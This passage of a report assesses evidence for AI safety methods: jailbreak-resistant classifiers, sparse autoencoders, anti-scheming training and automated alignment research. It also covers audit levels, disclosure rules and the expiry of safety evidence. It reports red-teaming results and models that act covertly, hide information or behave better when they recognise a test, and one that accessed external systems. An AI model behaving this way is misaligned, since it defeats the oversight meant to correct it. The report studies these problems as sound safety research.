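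Sharma and colleagues' improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content, and covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on automatically generated attacks, including some that used techniques absent from the training data. Anthropic's own summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that these attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Running the model cost 23.7% more.

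These figures depend heavily on the setting. When the team applied the improved approach to the prototype's full range of weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The attack success rates also depend on who wrote the attacks. On a sample of prompts from the paid red-teaming, a model with ordinary safety training but no classifiers gave harmful answers only about 14% of the time, and the prototype's classifiers cut this to 0.5%. This 28-fold reduction is similar to the roughly 20-fold reduction in the other test, but it is a drop of 13.5 percentage points rather than 81.6.

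At this stage the improved version had passed only automated tests. The human attackers had tested the prototype, which was a different system with different classifiers.

A public test in February 2025 changed the verdict on the improved approach. Anthropic invited people to attack it, giving them a week to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. About 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats and an estimated 3,700 hours. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

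It is tempting to conclude that the public version was weaker than the prototype, but the two outcomes are hardly enough to show it. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would be

e^(−4,720/3,700) ≈ 0.28

So the earlier clean result could easily have happened even if the prototype was just as breakable.

Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix the weakness they were exploiting. Both points are reasonable, but a determined attacker would also have more than a week and might not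 tell anyone about a jailbreak that worked.

Many early defences against adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to fool a classifier, also failed once people who knew how the defences worked attacked them.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that two kinds of attack got past the two-classifier design in further testing. Anthropic then rebuilt it in three steps. In the first, a single "exchange" classifier read each answer together with the prompt, which made disguised answers easier to recognise. In the second, a classifier that needed less compute screened everything and passed only suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the third, the production version, the first screen is a linear probe on the model's own activations, which takes almost no compute.

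Paid attackers tried to break each system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
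| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the previous generation got answers to all eight questions, but no attack on the production version did so in an estimated 1,736 hours.

The fall in overhead is large and easy to measure. The gain in robustness is less certain because it rests on very few events. If the production version had been as weak as the last generation, attackers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation also wrongly assumes that the attempts were independent. The guarded models differed between tests, and the team changed the questions and the payments partway through.

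Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert attackers outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. A clean result for the production version is therefore weak evidence of how well it would withstand such experts.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of running the classifiers in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, but their table shows that the previous generation had already reached 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before these classifiers.

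### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "latents" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each latent will match a concept people can understand, such as anger. Unlike a probe, which needs labelled examples of what it should detect, an SAE learns its dictionary without labels, so it might reveal problems nobody had thought to look for.

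In April 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind described scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. Nanda (2024) reports in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* that he and Arthur Conmy found a single latent for anger in GPT-2 XL, an old and fairly small language model. The latent did better on at least one measure, and no worse on another, than an existing "steering vector", a pattern that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. This early screening result was promising, but it covered only one emotion in one model.

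SAEs were hard to test properly because nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to compare the latents with. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported a practical test instead. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, such as understanding deception, they should already be able to do something that simpler tools could not. They wanted a task that people cared about for reasons unrelated to interpretability, and a fair comparison with a good baseline.

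The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Google's Gemma 2 9B model, even when a prompt included a jailbreak. The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 examples, including four kinds of jailbreak, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, including two kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because a detector that can use only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental features of the training data.

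An ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activations, was nearly perfect on both familiar and new data. A detector based on a single SAE latent could not fit the training examples. One based on about 20 latents fit them and passed a test on similar examples, but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

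Judged only by the test on similar examples, the 20-latent detector would have looked ready for promotion, but it did poorly on the new data. The linear probe did better on that data, so the task's difficulty alone does not explain the detector's poor result.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe did significantly worse on new data than a probe on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The reason is unclear. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. In that case, the SAE could be working as intended while the linear probe combines many clues.

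The SAEs did help the team find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe a little, since it might otherwise have learned the formatting and failed on new data.

But SAEs may not be necessary for this either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found that SAEs looked promising for spotting accidental correlations and poor-quality data, but then got similar results with simple methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about a follow-up study of sparse probing, describes its results as "substantially more negative" than those in a post a few months earlier. It also warns that how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations, which developers usually try to improve,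 may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

These studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind tests and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. However, Smith and colleagues also cite negative results from other papers on removing knowledge from models and on steering, the use that had looked promising in 2024. They found this pattern more persuasive than their own experiment, which they did not think justified a change of direction by itself.

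The DeepMind team then lowered the priority of basic SAE research. It still considers SAEs useful for exploring mysterious behaviour in models, and acknowledges that fundamental flaws are hard to distinguish from those a better design could fix. So the demotion applied to the claim that SAEs would transform interpretability, and to their use as detectors on tasks like this one.

Linear probes, the baseline, have done better. Smith and colleagues suggested that companies could use them for monitoring that takes little compute, and Anthropic's production classifiers now use them. The best probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested let about 1.4% of attacks succeed on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from past jailbreak attempts. They estimate that a similar probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate small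 classifier.

That is a much better record than deception probes have. One possible reason is that a harmful request is usually visible somewhere in the conversation, while a lie can look exactly like a sincere answer. If so, evidence for "linear probes" in general is of little use unless we know what the probes are meant to detect.

### Deliberative alignment against scheming

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported trying to train models not to scheme. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model a written policy and trains it to reason about the policy before it acts. The policy in this study concerned covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the people the model works for.

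The training greatly reduced covert actions, but some remained. The remaining failures matter more than the size of the reduction when judging a claim that a model will not scheme. Their frequency does not directly give a failure rate for ordinary use, because researchers design such tests to elicit covert actions.

The doubt about this result came from the study itself and not from a later test. The models sometimes recognised a test and behaved better when they did, so part of the reduction may come from better recognition. A simple formula shows how much recognition alone could explain:

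measured rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

Here *r* is the share of tests that the model recognises as tests, *a* is its rate of covert action in those tests, and *u* is its rate in the rest. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, and training increased only *r*, the measured rate could not fall below *a*.

Suppose that before training, a model acts covertly in 2% of the tests it recognises and 12% of the others. If its overall rate falls to 4% after training, better recognition could explain the whole change, because the model would only have to recognise 80% of the tests (*r* = 80%). If the rate falls to 0.5%, something else must have changed, because recognising every test would only lower the rate to 2%. That would be encouraging, although the model could have become more certain about which situations are tests, or better at hiding what it does.

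The check is only as good as the measurement of *r*, which silent recognition would distort.

Repeating the study on newer models may not resolve the question. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), one of the main developments of the previous year was that models more commonly distinguish tests from real use. A lower rate of covert action in a newer model could therefore be even harder to interpret than the original result.

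### Automated alignment researchers

In the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, the ten problems that AI agents tried to reduce also included power seeking, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, the agents worked on a small open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read about earlier methods, propose a new one, train the model for about 30 minutes and receive a score. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

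share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 27% but a geometric mean of zero. The agents therefore could not succeed by improving only on the easiest benchmark.

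They improved the scores for all ten failures, and the methods then went through several harder tests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A benchmark hidden from the agents | The top method beat the untreated model on all ten failures |
| Simulated conversations of one, three and five turns | The chosen method beat the untreated model in almost every case |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The gain on the hidden benchmark remained |
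| An early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | An alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model |

No test overturned the first result, unlike with the classifiers or SAEs. But most of these comparisons are with an untreated model, which is fairly easy to beat. The improvement also failed to generalise when agents optimised a method for only one benchmark. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. These did at least as well as the usual methods on the benchmarks the agents were optimising for. In the simulated conversations, however, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

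For a tougher comparison, the researchers asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose ideas. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

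The result is better evidence that repeated attempts help than that one group had better ideas. The human researchers submitted about four ideas per failure and could not revise them after seeing a score, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods and learned from each result. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check for lost capabilities and scored above zero, but researchers might have fixed this with a second attempt. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

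Thirty new runs that started from a human idea performed similarly to 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This comparison is a fairer test of whether human guidance helped, although both groups had access to the same published research by humans.

The test on Claude came closest to production conditions. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples. To limit side effects, the researchers rejected any solution that made the model recognise tests more often, refuse more harmless requests or get significantly worse on one of the ten failures. The first rule is a useful precaution after the experience with anti-scheming training.

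However, the 65% came from the same kind of simulated conversation that the agent was trying to improve. The small-model experiments used a separate hidden benchmark for the final score, but the published account of this test does not describe one. The score also covers only the ten failures, while Anthropic's full training has other aims, so the result does not show that 2,400 examples could replace that training.

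None of the tests measured behaviour with real users. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which they would need to do if a company applied the method early in development. The team tested for lost capabilities only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a more general danger. Even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, their work may contain systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, leaving everyone confident in a flawed result. This is most likely on tasks where people cannot easily judge the answer. Chen and colleagues avoided much of the problem by choosing failures that benchmarks can measure, but as a result, an error in the benchmarks could affect every method. Opus 4.8 was also both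 the researcher and the monitor that approved the code, so it might overlook the same mistake in both roles.

### Where the four methods stand on the ECAISA tiers

The placements in the table are this report's interpretation of the published evidence, and neither Navaie nor the developers assigned them. ECAISA grades claims by their use, so the table lists a specific claim for each method and compares the evidence for it with the requirements of its tier.

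| Method | Claim | Tier of the claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | They make universal jailbreaks for weapons questions much harder to find | T2, or T3 if a company relies on them to release a model | Close to T2, but short of T3 |
| Sparse autoencoders | They give better detectors than simple probes on new data | T1 | Tested at T1, with mostly negative results |
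| Deliberative alignment | It reduces the risk of scheming | T2 | Enough for T1 research, but not for the T2 claim |
| Methods from automated researchers | They reduce ten measured failures in the models tested | T1 | Close to T1, with no outside replication |

The classifiers have the strongest evidence because many outsiders have tried to break them and Anthropic has published both the successful and the failed attempts. UK and US government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked various versions. For T2, the classifiers mainly lack a structured uncertainty audit, since a discussion of limitations is not quite the same thing.

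Claims about such safeguards can easily become T3 claims. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. For a T3 claim, Anthropic would also have to address the details that Sharma and colleagues withheld to protect the system. ECAISA would allow the omissions if the company documented the reasons and set a date or condition for reconsidering them.

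The negative results on SAEs are good T1 evidence that simple probes are the better choice on these tasks. Navaie requires researchers to report null results at this tier, and the DeepMind team did so even though it had invested heavily in SAEs.

Deliberative alignment is the hardest to place. Apollo Research is separate from OpenAI but helped run the study, so its work was not an independent replication. An outside team would need to repeat the study and measure how much of the improvement remains when the model does not recognise the test. The automated researchers' methods are easier to check, because Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks. A claim that one of these methods made a deployed model safer would move to T2 or T3, where the present evidence would not be enough.

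Four hand-picked cases cannot show how often safety methods fail. All four come from large AI companies that had the money for further tests and published the results, so they are probably not typical. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to list methods when their first results appeared and follow all of them, as Entwistle and colleagues did with treatments tested in animals.

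## Who decides that a method has passed, and when does the pass lapse?

No organisation has the job of deciding when an AI safety method moves up a stage. NIST chooses which cryptographic methods become standards, and a drug regulator can keep a drug off the market, but a team that builds a filter or a probe has no such body to apply to. In practice, the people who want to rely on a method decide whether the evidence for it is good enough, and they are often the people who built it.

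### Five possible gatekeepers

| Gatekeeper | What they can examine | What they can refuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method's authors | All their own data and code | To make the claim | They want the method to work |
| The developer's safety team | The model's internals and live traffic | A release, if management lets them | Their employer wants the release |
| Journals, conferences and funders | What the authors submit | Publication or money | They usually decide once, and rarely have access to a private model |
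| Outside auditors | What the company agrees to share | A favourable report | The company often picks and pays them |
| Government institutes | What developers share or the law lets them demand | Approval, where a law gives them that power | They may lack the staff and speed |

A developer's own safety team knows the most about its safeguards but has the least independence. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company also said it was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems. A developer can therefore stop expensive work over a safety problem, but OpenAI had written the rules itself, was rewriting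 them at the time and stood to benefit from the run.

Journals and funders could make outside checks more common. Navaie suggests that conferences refuse papers in T2 and T3, the two higher-stakes tiers of ECAISA, unless they include a replication package, a report on adversarial testing and a list of uncertainties. Funders could reserve 5–10% of their safety budgets for teams that propose credible ways to refute well-known claims. This would also reduce the disadvantage to laboratories that pay for hostile tests of their own work and lose time to rivals that do not. But a company can avoid journal review by announcing a safeguard on its own website.

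It would be sensible to let authors decide whether their method passes the lowest rungs, where a mistake mostly wastes researchers' time, and to require somebody outside the team to decide once a company relies on the method for safety.

### What developers require of their own safeguards

Twelve companies have published frameworks for managing severe risks from their most capable models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that all twelve include safeguards for deployed models, nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. These counts date from December 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its policy.

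The frameworks are much less clear about how a company would prove that a safeguard works. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined requires "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk" before OpenAI releases a model with High capability, but someone still has to decide what is sufficient.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its ideal framework pairs a measure of risk with a measure of control. For example, if a model gives novices a certain amount of help with a biological weapon, a company could require the model's filter to survive 2,000 hours of expert attack. If the filter failed, the company would pause.

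| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for copying the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |

The third row covers safeguards and how companies monitor them, so it comes closest to measuring whether a framework requires proof that the safeguards work. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. For the risk of losing control of a model, where a deception probe would be relevant, they typically described open research questions. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors.

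Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down, so a low score does not prove that it tests its safeguards badly. Their criteria also follow an earlier framework by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos co-wrote the new study. But the scores do show that most companies have written down little that an outsider could hold them to.

Laws may make vague wording more attractive. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to do something "as appropriate." The European Union's Code of Practice at least calls for measurable levels of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with both sets of rules in mind, covers released models and some that the company uses only internally.

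The UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse are closer to a promotion procedure. A developer first states what the safeguards must achieve and how they are supposed to achieve it. It then collects evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan are enough. This order is useful because the developer has to define success before presenting its results. However, the developer still makes the final judgement unless somebody else has the power to reject it.

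### Four levels of audit

An outside auditor could make that judgement more credible. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies with the most capable models. At higher levels the auditors see more, trust the company less and cover more of what it does.

| Level | Access | What auditors take on trust | Scope | Rough cost | Feasible |
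|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of a model through an interface, with safety classifiers on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | One system, usually over a few weeks | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, safety documents and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | One or more systems and wider company practices, over months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
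| AAL-3 | All models, training data and safety-related messages | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The whole company, over years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Very little | The whole company, continuously | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

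The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels assume large investments soon after January 2026, when the paper appeared.

An AAL describes how confident the auditors are in their findings, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. An AAL therefore cannot serve as a method's rung on a ladder, but an audit can provide evidence for the upper rungs. At AAL-1, auditors can attack a model with its classifiers on and then off to measure how much the classifiers contribute. At AAL-2, they can repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

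The hypothetical deception probe would need at least an AAL-2 audit because it reads activations that an ordinary interface does not expose. If the auditors tested the probe itself, the audit could provide the independent check that ECAISA requires for a T2 claim.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, mainly because auditors would need to know that nobody had hidden anything important. For example, an employee can switch off a safety feature or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to whistleblowers and tracking a company's use of computing power, so that a large secret training run would leave a gap in the accounts.

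The auditors would also need to see the information that companies most want to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs could help, because they show that a statement about private data is true without revealing the data, but they still take too much computing power for practical use at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that keeps each side's information private during testing, though only on small models that were not in production. Even if these methods worked, the auditors would need continuous monitoring to know that their conclusions still held the next day.

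None of this helps much if the auditors need the company's goodwill. Even when the fee does not depend on the result, an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a public body that inspects the auditors' work and can revoke their credentials. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to fund the audit. Some of these researchers work at organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they might benefit from a larger market for audits. However, their concern about who pays applies to their own employers too.

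### Evidence that is too dangerous or confidential to publish

Public evidence is easier to check, but publishing every attack that got past a weapons filter would help future attackers. ECAISA has four disclosure levels for such cases.

| Level | What the authors release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, test procedure, overall results and, where legal, data |
| L1, redacted | Public files without the dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details, and a logged reason for the omissions |
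| L2, controlled access | Sensitive files, to vetted outsiders who agree to conditions |
| L3, delayed | An explanation now, and the files when the risk has fallen |

These levels grade openness, not the strength of the evidence. An L2 study that vetted experts have tried to refute may be more convincing than an L0 study that nobody has tried to repeat. L3 is the hardest level to reconcile with promotion. Researchers can meet the transparency rule by explaining the delay, but nobody can carry out the independent check that a T2 claim needs until the researchers release the files or give vetted outsiders early access.

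A committee decides what the authors may withhold. It includes the study's leader, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert, although a company's safety team can sometimes take the expert's place. The committee has to record who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level applies, and when to review the decision. It then publishes a short notice naming its members.

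Anyone who thinks the restriction is too broad can ask for a second committee, and at least half of its members must be new. For T3 claims, Navaie wants a permanent body like the boards that review the ethics of medical research. The first committee is not very independent, since the study's leader helps decide what critics may see. But those critics can question whoever signed the decision, which is better than only reading "withheld for safety reasons" at the end of a paper.

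### Can a ladder avoid becoming a checklist?

Once publication or a release depends on a rung, people will look for the cheapest way to reach it. A company could hire a weak red team, or fill its list of uncertainties with harmless ones. This is a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less useful once people treat it as a target. Navaie expects some gaming and proposes seven defences:

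- Conferences and funders check the files behind a random sample of papers.
- A lottery picks some T2 and T3 claims for outside replication or attack.
- Authors publish digital fingerprints of their files, so that others can detect later changes.
- Anyone can report an error in public, and the authors' replies stay on the record.
- Committees log every decision to withhold material.
- Red-team reports must state the threat, the attackers' limits and what counted as success.
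- Authors disclose any special access that an outsider trying to repeat the work would lack.

The random checks are the most promising, because authors cannot prepare only the papers that they expect somebody to examine. Whether they deter a dishonest team depends on the penalty. Faking a test pays if

money saved > chance of selection × chance that the check catches it × penalty

Suppose a company saves $200,000 by faking a test, a lottery picks 10% of claims to check, and each check has a 50% chance of catching a fake. To deter this, the penalty has to cost the company more than $4 million. Damage to its reputation might cost that much, but under Navaie's plan for spot checks, conferences and funders publish only the overall results, so they would have to act on individual failures too.

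The lottery covers only T2 and T3, so a laboratory could escape it by labelling a safety claim T1, even though Navaie expects the lottery to stop laboratories from avoiding verification by giving their strongest claims a lower tier. Somebody other than the authors needs to assign the tier, based on how people will use the claim.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that rigid audit standards encourage companies to tick boxes, while loose ones let them shop for a lenient auditor. They would keep the goals of audits stable but let the tests change, and would have auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. A second auditor with the same access could repeat an audit to see whether the conclusions agree.

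A safety case offers a different defence, because the developer must explain what the evidence shows. Many safety cases separate claims, arguments and evidence, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this structure to AI. For Model A, the claim might be that staff will stop seriously harmful lies. The argument would be that the probe flags such lies and that staff act on its flags. The evidence would include detection scores and a trial with the staff.

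After testing the probe on instructed lies, the company could tick "probe tested" and "staff trained" on a checklist, but a reader of the safety case could see that nothing connects that test to a claim about lies in general. A company can still write a persuasive argument around weak evidence, so somebody has to try to refute it. The checklist objection is therefore strongest against rungs that a team can reach by producing documents, and much weaker against rungs that require an outsider to attack the method and fail.

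### When the evidence no longer applies

Evidence about a safety method applies only to the version and configuration that researchers tested. If a company trains a model further, a probe tested on the earlier version might still work well, but the company will not know until it tests the probe again.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changes materially, the finding should automatically lose its status or go back for review. Demotion would then follow from a rule everyone knew in advance, without an argument about whether somebody had made a mistake. A company could write similar rules for the deception probe.

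| What changes | What lapses until the company retests | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains Model A further | Every score for the trained probe | Results for the probe-building recipe on other models |
| The company gives Model A new tools | Tests of the complete system | Scores for conversations without tools |
| The company redesigns the screen that shows flags | The trial with staff | The probe's detection scores |
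| Somebody publishes a successful attack | The claim that the probe resists attackers | Evidence on lies from models that are not trying to avoid the probe |

"Materially" is hard to define, and there is no consensus yet on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new audit. If every corrected typo voids the evidence, people will start to ignore the rule, but a few new words in a model's instructions can sometimes change its behaviour considerably.

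Companies that build on somebody else's model may not know when it changes. Lee and colleagues point out that the owner of a large model can update it without its customers' control, so a customer cannot freeze the configuration it has certified. A hospital that validated a safety filter around such a model would need advance notice of updates, a fixed version, or tests frequent enough to detect changes.

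Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, shows how software could enforce expiry. Each release has a signed manifest, a file that identifies the exact model, instructions, tools and routing of requests. A release may go live only if all of these hold:

- The signature is valid and the manifest has not expired.
- No finding that blocks release remains open.
- The checks on access, monitoring, rollback, security and approval have all passed.
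- The measured risk is within its limit in all six categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud.

After a material change, the release loses its admission and needs a new evaluation and new signatures. The monitoring software can restrict a model or restore an earlier version, but it cannot approve a release or change the limits. Demotion can therefore be automatic while promotion still needs people, which makes sense when a wrong promotion is more dangerous than a wrong demotion.

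SAGE also has a formula for safeguards that share a weakness. If several detectors must all miss an attack before it succeeds, the chance of a complete miss is at most

*γ* + (1 − *γ*) × *ε*₁ × *ε*₂ × …

where *γ* is the largest probability that something they share has failed, and each *ε* is the largest chance that one detector misses when the shared parts are working. With *γ* = 2% and two detectors that each miss 5% of attacks, the bound is about 2.2%. A third detector of the same quality lowers it only to 2.0%. If an update breaks one detector through a shared component, a company should therefore suspend the passes of every detector that uses it, even if nobody has yet seen the others fail.

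The manifest is a design, and Eslamimehr did not test the signing and rollback services in a working product. A signature shows only which people approved which files, so the manifest will preserve a bad result if the original test was bad.

### Are ladders too slow?

Strict expiry makes the objection about speed harder to answer. If a company releases a model every eight weeks and an audit takes twelve, each audit finishes four weeks after the company replaces the model. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

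Some evidence goes out of date faster than other evidence. How a company makes safety decisions, or how its staff respond to a probe's flags, may stay much the same through several models. Auditors could examine these once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident, and use automatic monitoring for whatever changes fastest. Evidence for a method's recipe can also build up across versions.

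OpenAI already combines scheduled reviews with triggers of this kind. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. A model that lasts eight weeks can be retired before a scheduled review is due, so only the triggers matter for it.

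Automated retests can cover the lower rungs quickly, though experts who adapt their attacks would still need time. A company could run 3,000 new, independent attacks overnight, and if none succeeded, it could have 95% confidence that the failure rate on such attacks was below about 0.1%. Reusing the same attacks for every version would be less informative, especially if developers had trained the model or filter on them. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies promise not to keep or train on auditors' questions without permission. They also suggest hiding recognisable text in the tests so that auditors can later detect whether a model has learned from them.

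While those experts work, a company could give the method a provisional pass. It might release the model to a small group, keep its older safeguard running, and list the missing tests with a deadline. If the tests were not finished by then, the pass would lapse. But without a limit on renewals, the company could keep renewing the pass indefinitely.

Requiring less evidence when the stakes are lower removes much of the remaining burden. An exploratory idea does not need an audit, and a filter for rude language needs less evidence than one that guards against biological weapons. When the stakes are highest, I find the objection that validation slows work down unconvincing.

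If collecting the evidence would take longer than the model will stay in use, the company lacks that evidence and can make a weaker claim, restrict the model or release it later.

A company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Rules that apply to every developer would reduce this pressure. Money is a smaller obstacle for the largest companies, since six AAL-1 audits a year would cost roughly $1.8–3.6 million. A university group could not pay that, so Navaie proposes replication grants, shared testing tools and free computing time for outside teams.
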